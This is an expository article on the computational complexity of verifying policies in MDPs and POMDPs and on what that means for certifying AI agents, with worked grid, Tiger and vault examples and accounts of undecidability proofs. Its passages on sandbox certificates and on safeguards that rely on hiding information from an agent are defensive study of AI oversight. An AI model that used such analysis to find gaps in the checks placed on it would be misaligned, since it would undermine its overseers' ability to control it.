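# MDP and POMDP verification complexity and the certification of advanced AI agents

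## Background: decision processes, policies and certificates

A Markov decision process, or MDP, is a mathematical model of an agent that makes a series of choices whose outcomes depend partly on chance. In a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, the agent may not know exactly what state it is in. Engineers use POMDPs to steer robots with noisy sensors, to plan treatment when a diagnosis is uncertain, and to infer what a caller wants from garbled speech. The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) describes current AI agents as MDPs in the simplest case and as POMDPs when the agent cannot access the full state, which is common in real deployments.

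A certificate is a checkable argument that an agent meets a stated requirement. Models that assign a probability to every outcome, including the bad ones, give reason to hope for such certificates, but some questions about POMDPs have no general algorithm and others take exponential time. Researchers disagree about whether the first obstacle to certifying advanced agents is these results or the lack of a trustworthy model of the agent's environment.

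### One grid, two models

An MDP consists of a finite set of states, one of which is the starting state, a finite set of actions, and a transition function $P$, where $P(s,a,s')$ is the probability that the world moves from state $s$ to state $s'$ when the agent takes action $a$. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) adds a reward for each state and action, which matters when the agent has something to maximise.

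*Synthesizing POMDP Policies* (Chakraborty, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a robot on a grid four cells wide and three high. Each of the 12 cells is a state. A move takes the robot to the neighbouring cell with probability 0.9 and leaves it in place with probability 0.1. Some cells are bad, and so is leaving the grid. The robot starts at the left end of the middle row, and its goal is to reach the right end, where it can shuttle between two safe cells for ever.

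Suppose first that the robot can read its own coordinates. Then the grid is an easy MDP. A failed move only delays the robot, because it sees that it has not moved and tries again. It eventually arrives with probability 1.

The robot in the paper sees only the colour of its cell, and the whole middle row is grey. That makes the grid a POMDP, which is an MDP with a set of observations and a rule that links states to observations. If every state has its own observation, the POMDP is just an ordinary MDP. The floor and the motors are the same as before, but the robot can no longer notice a failed move. It can go right three times and then turn upward, but all three moves succeed only with probability $0.9^3 = 0.729$, and otherwise it turns too early.

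### Policies, memory and belief

A policy is a rule that chooses the agent's next action from what it has observed so far. A memoryless policy uses only the current state, and for many objectives in MDPs some memoryless policy is optimal. In a POMDP, a policy based only on the current observation may not be enough. The grid robot, for example, has to go right on some grey cells and up on another. A rule based only on the current colour can't do this, so the robot has to count. In general, a POMDP policy takes the whole history of observations and actions as input, and histories grow without limit.

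The agent can condense its history into a belief, a probability distribution over the states it might be in. After three attempted moves to the right, the robot's belief is 0.729 for the right end of the row, 0.243 for one cell short, 0.027 for two cells short and 0.001 for not having moved at all. Here the observations carry no information, because grey follows grey. Usually they carry some, and the agent then updates its belief $b$ by Bayes' rule. After action $a$ and observation $o$, the new probability of state $s$ is

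$$b'(s) = \frac{\sum_{r} b(r)\,T(o,s \mid r,a)}{\sum_{s'}\sum_{r} b(r)\,T(o,s' \mid r,a)}$$

where $T(o,s \mid r,a)$ is the probability of moving from state $r$ to state $s$ and observing $o$. The numerator adds up all the ways of arriving at $s$ while seeing $o$. The denominator rescales the results so that they sum to 1.

In the Tiger POMDP, a standard toy problem, a tiger is behind one of two doors, and the agent can listen before opening one. Suppose listening identifies the tiger's door correctly 85% of the time. An agent that starts by assigning equal probability to each door and hears a growl on the left raises its probability for the left door to 0.85. A second growl on the left raises it to $0.85^2/(0.85^2+0.15^2)$, about 0.97, while a growl on the right would return it to 0.5. Further growls on the left bring the probability closer to 1, but it never reaches 1. The agent can therefore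 reach infinitely many beliefs even though the tiger has only two possible locations, and this causes much of the difficulty of POMDPs.

A finite-state controller is a policy whose memory can take only finitely many values, called nodes. For each node and observation, it specifies an action and the next node. The robot's plan needs four nodes, three for the moves to the right and a last one in which it goes up from grey and down from blue. Once the controller is fixed, no choices remain, so the pair of cell and node evolves by chance alone, as a Markov chain with 12 × 4 = 48 states. Any program running on a machine with fixed memory is in principle a finite-state controller, though the number of nodes may be extremely large.

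### Specifications and thresholds

A specification is the formal statement of what the agent must do or avoid. It may require the agent to reach some set of states, to stay out of another, or to do the first without ever doing the second. Because chance is involved, it often comes with a threshold, as in "the chance of ever reaching a bad state is below 1 in 1,000":

$$\Pr(\text{the agent ever reaches a bad state}) < 0.001$$

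The word "ever" makes the specification strict. An agent with a one-in-a-million risk of failure at each step reaches the allowed total of one in a thousand after about a thousand steps, and if it keeps running at that risk, its probability of failing approaches 1. Over unlimited time, an agent can meet the specification only if its risk per step falls towards zero, as the robot's does once it reaches its safe pair of cells. A weaker specification covers only a fixed number of steps.

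Given a specification, checking means deciding whether a particular policy meets it, and synthesis means finding a policy that meets it or deciding that none exists. The two problems differ greatly in difficulty.

### How hard a question can be

Complexity theorists classify problems by how the time or memory needed to solve them grows with the size of the input, which here is the written-out model with all its states and probabilities. A problem is in the class P if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size $n$, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$. At a billion steps per second, an algorithm that takes $n^3$ steps handles an input of size 100 in a millisecond, while one that takes $2^n$ steps needs about 40 trillion years.

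Some of the central questions can be answered in polynomial time. One is computing the maximum probability of reaching a target in an MDP, as Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) recall in *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs*. Another, as Chakraborty and colleagues point out, is checking a finite-state controller against a safety threshold in a POMDP, since this reduces to analysing a finite Markov chain.

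NP is the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check, whether or not they are quick to find. Lance Fortnow's example, in the Computational Complexity post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), is finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Anyone with the data can check a list of 300 names by going through the pairs, but nobody knows a way to find such a list that is significantly faster than trying all the groups. The hardest problems in NP are called NP-complete, and a fast algorithm for any of them would yield fast algorithms for all of NP. Whether such an algorithm exists is the P versus NP question, which was still open in December 2026. *Limit-sure reachability for small memory policies in POMDPs is NP-complete* (2024) is about one NP-complete problem, that of deciding whether policies with little memory can bring the chance of reaching a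 target as close to 1 as desired.

PSPACE is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. Theorists suspect that PSPACE is much larger than P, but nobody has proved it. Ryan Williams gave the reason for the suspicion in Quanta Magazine's *For Algorithms, a Little Memory Outweighs a Lot of Time* (2025): "You can reuse space, but you can't reuse time." Deciding whether some policy can collect a given total reward in a POMDP within a fixed number of steps is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems in the class.

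EXPTIME is the class of problems solvable in exponential time, and EXPTIME-complete problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm. Deciding whether a POMDP has a policy that stays safe with probability 1 is EXPTIME-complete, according to *The Complexity of Approximating the Value in Revealing POMDPs with Long-Run Average Objectives* (2026). *Revealing POMDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) gives the same classification for reaching a target with probability 1.

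Undecidable problems are harder than all of these, because no algorithm answers them correctly on every input, however long it runs. Synthesis for a POMDP with a safety threshold is one of them. Chakraborty and colleagues prove that if any policy beats the threshold, some finite-state controller does. An algorithm could therefore list all the controllers, smallest first, and check each in turn until it finds one that beats the threshold. If there isn't one, the search runs for ever, and no algorithm can recognise every such case. Problems about reaching a target are harder still, since Madani, Hanks and Condon proved in 2003 that no algorithm can even approximate the best probability of success to within one third on every POMDP.

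All these classifications concern the worst case. They leave open that a particular POMDP, or a whole family of them, is easy.

### Verifiers and certificates

A verifier is a procedure that passes or rejects a system. It is sound if it never passes an unsafe system, and complete if it passes every safe one. This sense of "complete" is unrelated to the one in "NP-complete". Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a verifier that rejects everything is sound and one that passes everything is complete. In practice, people who care about safety insist on soundness and give up some completeness. The synthesis method of Chakraborty and colleagues makes this tradeoff. Every controller it returns has passed an exact check, but on some solvable problems it stops without finding a controller or never stops.

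A verifier that reports an upper bound on the probability of failure is sound if the true probability within the model never exceeds that bound. If a sound verifier reports a bound of 0.0004, the system meets a limit of 1 in 1,000 within the model. If it reports 0.002, the system may still meet the limit, because the bound may be loose.

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) say that a certificate for an AI system must contain an environment model, a specification and a verifier. The environment model, which they call a world model, formally describes how the world responds to the agent's actions. The verifier produces evidence, ideally a proof, that the agent meets the specification relative to the environment model. A proof can be very hard to find and still easy to check, and a proof checker can be written by people in a few hundred lines of code.

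The environment model is needed because people care about outcomes. Without one, a verifier can establish facts about inputs and outputs, such as that a chatbot never prints a certain string, but not that nobody is harmed by what it prints. Dalrymple and colleagues want the model to cover every future effect that bears on the specification. Where feasible, they want it to over-approximate, which means allowing everything the real system can do and possibly more, so that safety proved on the model holds in the world. They also rank environment models by how much safety each kind would provide.

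A safety proof holds only relative to the environment model. On the grid, a model checker confirms that the four-node controller stays safe with probability above 0.7. If the real floor is a little more slippery, so that moves succeed with probability 0.8 instead of 0.9, the chance of completing the three moves drops to 0.512. The proof still contains no error, but it no longer supports the claim about the robot. MDPs assume precisely known transition probabilities, and Suilen and colleagues call that requirement "often prohibitive in practice".

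### The two rival claims

Some researchers argue that the limits of computation rule out certification. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that no algorithm can certify a highly expressive general AI infallibly, completely and in a feasible amount of time. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, cites hardness results as one reason why certification across open-ended conditions is generally infeasible. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) says that verifying such a system's incentives could be as hard as solving a huge POMDP.

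The other camp holds that certification fails earlier, because we lack a trustworthy model of the environment. Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that even with a proof that relies on a world model, someone must still show that the model matches reality closely enough. On this view, even a verifier with unlimited computing power would lack a reliable model.

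## Stating the claim: this agent, every agent, or some safe agent

"The robot is safe on this grid" can mean at least three things, and they take very different amounts of computation to establish. Fix an environment model, a set of bad states and a limit $\lambda$ on the probability of ever reaching one. The claims are then:

- This agent is safe: the policy that somebody has actually built reaches a bad state with probability below $\lambda$.
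- Every agent is safe: no policy whatever reaches a bad state with probability above $\lambda$.
- Some safe agent exists: at least one policy reaches a bad state with probability below $\lambda$.

Suppose the environment is a POMDP that runs without a time limit. If this agent is a finite-state controller, an algorithm can decide in polynomial time whether it is safe. No algorithm can decide, for all POMDPs, whether every agent is safe or whether some safe agent exists.

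### Checking this agent

When the world is in state $s$ and the controller is in node $n$, the controller receives the observation $O(s)$. It takes the action $\gamma(n,O(s))$ and moves to the node $\delta(n,O(s))$, where $\gamma$ and $\delta$ are the two tables that define it. The product of the POMDP and the controller has one state for each pair $(s,n)$, and it moves from $(s,n)$ to $(s',n')$ with probability

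$$P^{\times}\big((s,n),(s',n')\big) = \begin{cases} P\big(s,\gamma(n,O(s)),s'\big) & \text{if } n' = \delta(n,O(s)),\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The right-hand side depends only on the current pair and leaves nothing to choose, so the product is a Markov chain. The controller still can't see $s$, but the verifier has the model and can work through every $s$, so it doesn't face partial observability. The controller's limited view affects the chain only through $\gamma$ and $\delta$, which depend on $O(s)$ rather than $s$.

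To find the probability of harm, let $x(s,n)$ be the chance of ever reaching a bad state from the pair $(s,n)$. It is 1 if $s$ is bad and 0 if no path leads from the pair to a bad state. For every other pair,

$$x(s,n) = \sum_{s'} P\big(s,\gamma(n,O(s)),s'\big)\; x\big(s',\delta(n,O(s))\big).$$

This is one linear equation for each unknown, and standard elimination solves $m$ such equations in roughly $m^3$ arithmetic operations.

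For the 48 pairs of the grid robot and its four-node controller, that is on the order of 100,000 operations. Most of these pairs never occur. The robot starts in the first cell of the middle row with its controller in the first node, and each attempted move advances the node whether or not the robot moves. It can therefore pass through only 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 pairs during the three moves to the right.

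If we count every early turn as a failure, working backwards by hand gives the same 0.729 as before. The chance of staying safe is 1 from the fourth cell and fourth node, 0.9 from the third cell and third node, 0.81 from the second cell and second node, and 0.729 from the start, which meets a threshold of 0.7.

The same check also catches bad controllers. In one run of their method that Chakraborty and colleagues describe, the first candidate had a single node and always went right. Four successful moves take the robot off the grid, and the first four moves all succeed with probability $0.9^4$, about 0.66. The requirement allowed a failure probability of less than 0.3, so the model checker rejected the candidate. Given unlimited time, that candidate leaves the grid with probability 1.

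This way of checking is much older than the grid example. In *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning*, Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk used the same product to evaluate plans that may loop. They placed the problem in PL, a class inside P whose problems parallel computers can solve very fast.

All this assumes that someone has written out the model state by state and the controller node by node. Engineers often use a compressed, or factored, form instead, which describes a state by a set of true-or-false variables and an action by its effect on each variable. Twenty variables give about a million states, and each additional variable doubles the number. For models in this form, Littman and colleagues prove that evaluating a single given looping plan is PSPACE-complete.

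Compressing the policy has a similar effect. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* deals with POMDPs that run for a finite number of steps under a policy with a short description. Computing the expected reward of such a policy is complete for PP, a class between NP and PSPACE. A typical PP problem is to decide whether more than half of the possible assignments to a formula's variables make it true.

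### Bounding every agent

The claim that every agent is safe is a claim about the environment. If it is true, nobody has to understand how a particular agent works, and the certificate stays valid when the developer retrains the agent or a thief replaces it. But on the grid the claim is false for any limit below 1, because a robot that keeps moving left from its starting cell leaves the grid with probability 1. The claim can be true only where something outside the agent, such as a wall or a lock, restricts what its actions can do.

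To decide the claim exactly, one must determine whether any policy can reach a bad state with probability above $\lambda$. Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999) proved in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning* that no algorithm can always tell whether any plan succeeds with probability above a given threshold. Their result applies directly if reaching a bad state counts as success.

The problem is undecidable because no algorithm can confirm the absence of a harmful policy in every case, and that absence is what the certifier wants to establish. If a harmful policy exists, it exceeds the limit within some finite number of steps, so a search through all policies for one step, then two, then three, will eventually find it. If none exists, the search never ends.

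There is a sound shortcut, which is to pretend that the agent sees everything. Replace the POMDP by the MDP with the same states, actions and probabilities, and compute the highest probability with which any policy in that MDP reaches a bad state. Every policy of the real agent is also available to an all-seeing one, which can simply ignore the extra information. So

$$p_{\text{POMDP}} \le p_{\text{MDP}},$$

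where each $p$ is the highest probability of harm that any policy can bring about (or get arbitrarily close to). If $p_{\text{MDP}}$ is at most $\lambda$, every real agent is safe within the model, however much memory it has and however it came by its policy. In effect the MDP is an over-approximation of the agent instead of the world.

The MDP is easy to solve. Let $v(s)$ be the highest probability of reaching a bad state from $s$. Then $v(s)=1$ for bad states, and for the others

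$$v(s) = \max_{a} \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\, v(s').$$

The smallest non-negative solution is the right one, and linear programming finds it in polynomial time. *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) showed that the standard MDP problems are P-complete, or among the hardest in P. Parallel computers probably can't speed them up much, but they remain tractable on an ordinary computer.

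Checking the MDP instead of the POMDP can cause false alarms, because the agent in the MDP sees the full state. Suppose a vault has a random four-digit code and locks for good after three wrong guesses. An agent that doesn't know the code opens the vault with probability at most 3 in 10,000, so with a limit of 1 in 1,000 the claim about every agent is true. But in the MDP the code is part of the state, so the agent can read it and open the vault at the first attempt. The bound is then 1, and the verifier rejects a safe system. If the agent instead has a button that works one time in 10,000 and jams after three presses, seeing the full state doesn't help, and the bound is about 0.0003, which is the true figure. A certifier who uses this shortcut therefore can't count safeguards that rely on hiding information from the agent, only those that would still limit it if it saw everything.

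Giving the imaginary agent a little less information might reduce the false alarms, but it can make the check harder to compute. Bovy, Probine and colleagues (2026), in *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs*, study agents that see the true state with a fixed probability at each step and otherwise see nothing. Deciding whether such an agent can collect a given reward over a finite number of steps is already NP-complete. The shortcut seems to take little computation because it assumes the agent sees the true state at every step.

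*Probabilistic Propositional Planning* (Littman, 1997) proves that when the model is in compressed form, deciding whether a successful plan exists is EXPTIME-complete, or PSPACE-complete if the plan may take only polynomially many steps. These results are for agents that see the whole state, so they apply to the MDP in the shortcut. Accepting an approximate answer doesn't remove the difficulty in general. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, 2011) shows that for compressed MDPs, even finding a policy within a fixed distance of the best takes more than polynomial time.

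### Finding some safe agent

A designer who has not yet built anything wants to know whether a safe agent is possible. This question is undecidable because no algorithm can confirm in every case that no safe policy exists. If one does exist, however, a search will find one, because Chakraborty and colleagues proved that finite memory suffices.

This isn't obvious, since a policy may use its whole unbounded history. Roughly, it holds because an agent whose risk of future failure never falls toward zero will almost surely fail eventually. Suppose a policy stays safe forever with probability 0.75, and the threshold is 0.7. In almost all of the runs that stay safe, the agent reaches a belief from which it can remain safe with certainty, or as near to certainty as we like. The grid robot reaches certainty when it sees the blue cell and knows where it is, while in the Tiger problem beliefs approach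 certainty without ever reaching it. All but a small fraction of the safe runs reach such a belief within some finite number of steps $d$, so we can pick $d$ large enough to keep the total probability of staying safe above 0.7.

The controller then needs to remember its history for only $d$ steps, and there are finitely many histories of that length. When it reaches one of the good beliefs, it switches to a policy that stays safe with certainty. Finite memory is enough for this policy too, because staying safe with certainty depends only on which states are possible, and a finite set of states has finitely many subsets.

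The theorem gives no way to calculate $d$ from the POMDP, and no algorithm can calculate how many nodes are enough. If one could, a designer could check every controller up to that size and know after a finite amount of work whether a safe agent exists, but that problem is undecidable.

Enumeration also quickly becomes too slow. A controller specifies an action and a next node for each combination of node and observation. With four moves and three colours, there are 64 controllers with one node, 262,144 with two, and $16^{12}$, or about 280 trillion, with four. At a million checks per second, checking all the four-node controllers would take about nine years.

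Chakraborty and colleagues reach the four-node controller on their second attempt. They query a sampling-based planner for its action after particular histories, build a small controller that takes the same actions, and check it exactly. When the check fails, they use the paths that led to harm to choose which histories to query next.

They also tested the method on a corridor where a robot has to go right 50 times and then down. It found a verified controller with 53 nodes in under three minutes. PAYNT, a tool that works through controllers of increasing size, found none in ten minutes. (The model checker Storm needed about a second, with a policy that makes random choices.)

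A designer can sometimes prove that no safe agent exists. One way is to compute the best possible chance of staying safe for, say, 50 steps. If that is too low, no policy can do better over unlimited time. Another way is to check whether the all-seeing agent can stay safe. If it can't, no real agent can. On some POMDPs neither test gives an answer, and no other procedure can settle all of these cases.

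The claim about some agent also differs from the other two when the designer is unsure of the model and has, say, ten candidates. Certifying this agent means checking it against each candidate, which is ten times the work, and bounding every agent means solving ten MDPs. Finding a single policy that does well in all ten brings back partial observability, because the agent doesn't know which candidate it is in. Bovy and colleagues report that this problem is PSPACE-complete over a finite number of steps, even if the agent sees the whole state within each candidate.

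Designers often shrink the search by limiting the agent's memory. The extreme case is a memoryless policy, which responds only to the current observation. Checking a proposed memoryless policy is quick, so deciding whether a suitable one exists is in NP. *Complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision process problems* (Mundhenk, Goldsmith and colleagues, 2000) is among the papers that classify this problem as NP-complete.

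Lusena and colleagues sketch the proof, which turns a logical formula into a POMDP. The formula is a list of clauses, such as "$x_1$ or not $x_3$ or $x_4$", and the problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause. The POMDP has one state for each appearance of a variable in a clause. The agent sees only which variable it is at, and it answers true or false. If the answer satisfies the clause, the agent moves to the next clause. Otherwise it moves to the next variable in the same clause, or fails if none are left. Because the agent has no memory and can't see which clause it is in, it has to give the same answer every time it sees $x_1$. It succeeds exactly when its answers satisfy the whole formula, so finding a good memoryless policy is at least as hard as solving the formula.

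Allowing a fixed number of memory nodes doesn't change the classification, since a controller with memory is a memoryless policy on the product of the world and the controller's nodes.

### The classes side by side

Except in the first row of the table, the question is whether some policy beats a given threshold. "Explicit" means the model lists every state, and "finite horizon" means the number of steps is at most polynomial in the size of the model.

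| Problem | Complexity | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed controller, explicit POMDP | Polynomial time | Chakraborty and colleagues |
| Explicit MDP | P-complete | Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis |
| MDP in compressed form | EXPTIME-complete; PSPACE-complete for polynomially many steps | Littman |
| POMDP, finite horizon | PSPACE-complete | Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis |
| POMDP, infinite horizon | Undecidable | Madani and colleagues |
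| POMDP, memoryless policies | NP-complete | Lusena and colleagues |

Small changes to a problem can move it to a different complexity class. The last row is for policies that don't randomise. *On the Computational Complexity of Stochastic Controller Optimization in POMDPs* (2011) shows that if the agent may choose its actions at random and rewards are discounted over unlimited time, the problem is NP-hard and in PSPACE. A proof that it is in NP would settle long-standing open questions. The undecidable row also has exceptions. *Optimal Cost Almost-sure Reachability in POMDPs* (Chatterjee, Chmelík and colleagues, 2014) shows that when an agent must reach a target with probability 1 and each step has a positive cost, an algorithm can approximate the lowest expected cost as closely as one likes, but its worst-case running time is doubly exponential.

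### Which claim a certifier makes

Someone who certifies a trained agent usually makes a claim about this agent, because training has already produced a policy and the certifier has to say whether it meets the specification. Certificates as Dalrymple and colleagues define them also have this form. So the first row of the table normally applies, and the undecidability of synthesis isn't a direct obstacle. That theorem is about searching for a policy, and the developer has already found one, by a method that came with no guarantee.

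Polynomial time in the number of nodes may still be far too long, because a program with one kilobyte of working memory can have up to $2^{8192}$ nodes. An agent that keeps learning after deployment is still one policy, but its memory then includes everything it might learn.

The claim about every agent suits people responsible for the surroundings, such as the builders of a sandbox that will hold many different agents. It may also suit a developer who releases a new version every few weeks, because a certificate about this agent requires a new check for each version, whereas a bound on every agent has to be proved only once for each sandbox. The developer would have to accept the false alarms and probably redesign the sandbox until its safety no longer depended on anything the agent might find out.

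## What the undecidability theorem requires and which certificates it blocks

No algorithm can decide, for all POMDPs, whether every agent is safe. The proof comes from the theory of probabilistic finite automata, a simpler kind of machine, and uses an agent that observes nothing.

### Automata and blind agents

A probabilistic finite automaton, or PFA, reads a string of symbols one at a time and moves at random among finitely many states. For each symbol $\sigma$, a matrix $M_\sigma$ lists the probability of moving from any state to any other. Some states are accepting, and the automaton accepts a string if it is in one of them when the string ends. Let $\pi$ list the starting probabilities, and let $f$ have a 1 for each accepting state and a 0 for each of the others. The probability of accepting the string $\sigma_1\sigma_2\dots\sigma_m$ is then

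$$\pi^T M_{\sigma_1} M_{\sigma_2}\cdots M_{\sigma_m} f.$$

The emptiness problem is to decide whether a probabilistic finite automaton accepts any string with probability above a threshold $\lambda$. This problem is undecidable for every fixed $\lambda$ strictly between 0 and 1. *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable* (Rote, 2024) surveys the known proofs.

A PFA is a POMDP with only one observation. The symbols are the agent's actions. Every state looks the same, so the agent learns nothing from acting, and its policy is a string of actions fixed in advance. Choosing at random among several strings doesn't help, because the average of their acceptance probabilities can't exceed the highest one. If the accepting state is the bad state and the automaton never leaves it, then "some string has an acceptance probability above $\lambda$" means the same as "some agent does harm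 with probability above $\lambda$". An algorithm that could decide the second statement for every POMDP would also solve the emptiness problem.

In 1969, Masakazu Nasu and Namio Honda gave the first proof that the emptiness problem is undecidable. Later writers have mostly credited it to Azaria Paz, whose 1971 book reproduced it. Volker Claus published another proof in 1981. Anne Condon and Richard Lipton found a quite different one in 1989, as a by-product of work on interactive proofs, using ideas of Rūsiņš Freivalds. Ten years later, Madani and colleagues, including Condon, extended the result to planning and to several kinds of POMDP, including those where the agent must avoid certain states. The journal version, *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* (Madani, Hanks and Condon, 2003), answered a question about POMDPs with no time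 limit that Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis had left open in 1987.

### How the Condon–Lipton proof works

Condon and Lipton showed how to turn any computer program into a PFA that accepts some string with high probability if the program halts, and accepts every string with only low probability if it doesn't. No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program halts, so none can solve the emptiness problem.

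The programs run on a two-counter machine, a very simple computer with finitely many internal states and two counters, each holding a non-negative whole number. At each step, the machine checks which counters are at zero, raises each counter by 1, lowers it by 1 or leaves it unchanged, and moves to its next state. Marvin Minsky proved in 1961 that such a machine can simulate any computer.

A run of the machine can be written out as a string, called a record, that lists each moment in order. If the counters stand at 3 and 2 and the internal state is $q$, that moment is written 00011$q$. An automaton with ordinary finite memory can check most of a record: that both counters start at zero, that the internal states follow the rules, and that the last one is the halting state. But it can't check that each block of 0s or 1s has the right length compared with the matching block in the previous moment,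 because the counters can grow beyond anything a fixed memory can hold.

This is where the coins come in. Suppose the automaton reads $i$ copies of the letter a and then $j$ copies of b, and has to judge whether $i=j$. It flips a red coin twice for each a, an orange coin twice for each b, and a blue and a green coin once for every letter of either kind. A coin is lucky if it comes up heads every time. The automaton also keeps track of the remainder when $i-j$ is divided by 12, and answers "Different" if the remainder isn't zero. If it is zero, the coins decide:

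- "Different" if red or orange was lucky and neither blue nor green was.
- "Same" if blue or green was lucky and neither red nor orange was.
- "Undecided" in all other cases.

When $i=j$, each coin gets $2i$ flips, so "Same" and "Different" are equally likely. When the numbers differ, either red or orange gets fewer flips than blue and green, so it is more likely to stay lucky. For 10 a's and 22 b's, red gets 20 flips and is lucky with probability $2^{-20}$, about one in a million. Blue and green get 32 flips each, and the chance that at least one is lucky is about $2^{-31}$. That makes "Different" about $2^{11}$, or 2,048, times as likely as "Same". The remainder test ensures that unequal numbers differ by at least 12 whenever the result depends on the coins, so the factor is never below 2,048.

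This checker nearly always returns "Undecided", so a single use of it is almost worthless. It matters because it compares numbers of any size with a fixed amount of memory. Rote reduced it to 173 states.

To test a whole record, the automaton runs a checker on every pair of successive values of each counter, adjusted for the steps that should add or subtract 1. It outputs CORRECT if every checker outputs "Same", INCORRECT if every checker outputs "Different", and nothing otherwise. CORRECT and INCORRECT are equally likely for a true record, but a false record has at least one mistake, which makes INCORRECT at least 2,048 times as likely as CORRECT.

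Each copy of the record rarely produces a report, so the string repeats the record many times to make the verdict reliable. The automaton accepts as soon as it gets one CORRECT report, and rejects if it gets ten INCORRECT reports first or the string runs out. If the record is true, ten INCORRECT reports come first with probability $2^{-10}$, which is less than 0.001, so a string with enough copies is accepted with probability above 0.99. If the machine never halts, every record is false, and the automaton rejects any string with probability at least 0.99.

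This can be described as a POMDP in which an agent types blindly at the keypad of a locked door, with the automaton inside the lock. Rote shows that two keys are enough and that the lock needs no randomness beyond fair coin flips. Some agent can open the door almost surely if the program halts, but no agent has more than a 1% chance if it doesn't.

### A margin or a small model doesn't help

The problem remains undecidable even if an algorithm only has to separate clearly safe environments from clearly dangerous ones. For any $\varepsilon>0$, we can modify the door, by waiting for more than ten INCORRECTs and replacing 12 with a large enough number, so that either some string has an acceptance probability of at least $1-\varepsilon$, or no string has one above $\varepsilon$. No algorithm can always tell which. So no algorithm can estimate the greatest possible probability of harm to within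 0.49 on every POMDP, which is a larger error than the limit of one third mentioned earlier.

The problem also arises in small models. The automaton in the Condon–Lipton proof can be huge, but Rote (2024), in *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable for a Fixed Automaton*, proved that the emptiness problem is undecidable for a single automaton with seven states and six symbols. (The abstract gives five symbols, but the theorem and its proof have six.) The transition probabilities are fixed, and only the starting distribution varies. Claus had shown that the problem is decidable for two states, but the cases from three to six states remain open.

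Rote's proof starts from the Post correspondence problem, a puzzle in which the player gets a list of word pairs and must find a sequence of them whose first words, joined together, spell the same thing as their second words. With the pairs (a, ab) and (bb, b), for example, taking them in order gives abb both ways. No algorithm can decide for every such puzzle whether it has a solution, even if all the puzzles have seven pairs and only one word differs from puzzle to puzzle. Rote turns each pair into a matrix so that multiplying matrices joins words. The pair that must come first goes into the starting distribution, and the other six become the six symbols.

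The digits of the starting probabilities encode the varying word, which can be of any length, so the model is small only in its number of states. A solution that uses ten pairs and a joined word of 40 digits raises the acceptance probability to less than $10^{-100}$ above the threshold of 1/7. Each further symbol makes the difference from 1/7 a hundred times smaller, so someone who tolerates an error of one in a million could answer "about 1/7" for all but the shortest strings.

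A slightly larger automaton overcomes that objection. In 2010, Hugo Gimbert and Youssouf Oualhadj found a way to magnify a small margin. Suppose the threshold is 1/2 and some string has an acceptance probability of 0.501. A new automaton works in rounds, each starting with a coin flip. On heads, it accepts if the old automaton accepts 1,000 copies of the string in succession. On tails, it rejects if the old automaton rejects 1,000 in succession. Otherwise it goes on to the next round. When it stops, it is more likely to have accepted than rejected by a factor of $(0.501/0.499)^{1000}$, about 55, and more copies per round raise the factor without limit. Rote uses this method to obtain an undecidable problem with 15 states, six symbols and an arbitrarily wide gap, although the transition probabilities then vary from case to case.

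### What each assumption contributes

The theorem assumes that the agent has unlimited time and memory, that the claim is about all policies, that the limit on the probability of harm lies strictly between 0 and 1, and that the observations may never reveal the state. If a certifier can drop one of these assumptions, an algorithm may be able to solve the resulting problem.

The theorem requires unlimited time. With a fixed number of steps, there are only finitely many histories and so finitely many policies to compare, which makes the problem decidable.

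Whether the door is safe depends heavily on how much time the agent has. If the program halts after $m$ steps, the agent has to type the record about $5\cdot 4^{m^2}$ times to open the door, by Rote's estimate. For $m=10$ that is about $8\times10^{60}$ copies, which would take far longer than the age of the universe even at a billion copies a second. The door could therefore truthfully be certified as safe for the next hundred years, although an agent with unlimited time would almost surely open it.

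**Discounting and tolerated error.** Discounting makes later harm count for less. If harm at step $t$ counts as $\gamma^t$, with $\gamma$ below 1, then harm after step $T$ adds at most $\gamma^T$ to the total. With $\gamma=0.99$, a certifier who stops after 688 steps misses less than 0.001. If the certifier accepts a small error, the problem therefore reduces to one with a time limit.

Discounting and a tolerated error make the question decidable only when combined. Madani and colleagues proved that the question stays undecidable with discounting if the answer must be exact, since the true value can lie too close to the limit for any fixed number of steps to tell them apart. Tolerating an error without discounting isn't enough either, because the undiscounted question is undecidable even when a gap separates the values to be distinguished.

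Most people who ask for a safety certificate don't think that harm next year matters less than harm today. Discounting makes more sense as a description of an agent that may stop. If the operator's system has a 1% chance of shutting the agent down after each step, $0.99^t$ is the probability that the agent is still running after $t$ steps, and the discounted figure is the actual probability of harm.

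**Unlimited memory.** Assuming that the agent's memory is finite isn't enough to avoid undecidability. *POMDPs under Probabilistic Semantics* (2013) points out that the undecidability results for PFAs carry over to controllers with finite memory, and the keypad example shows why. The agent only needs to type one record in a loop, without counting the copies. A record of a ten-step run has at most 122 symbols, so a controller with 122 nodes could type it for ever. But programs can run for any number of steps before they halt, so no fixed number of nodes is enough for all doors.

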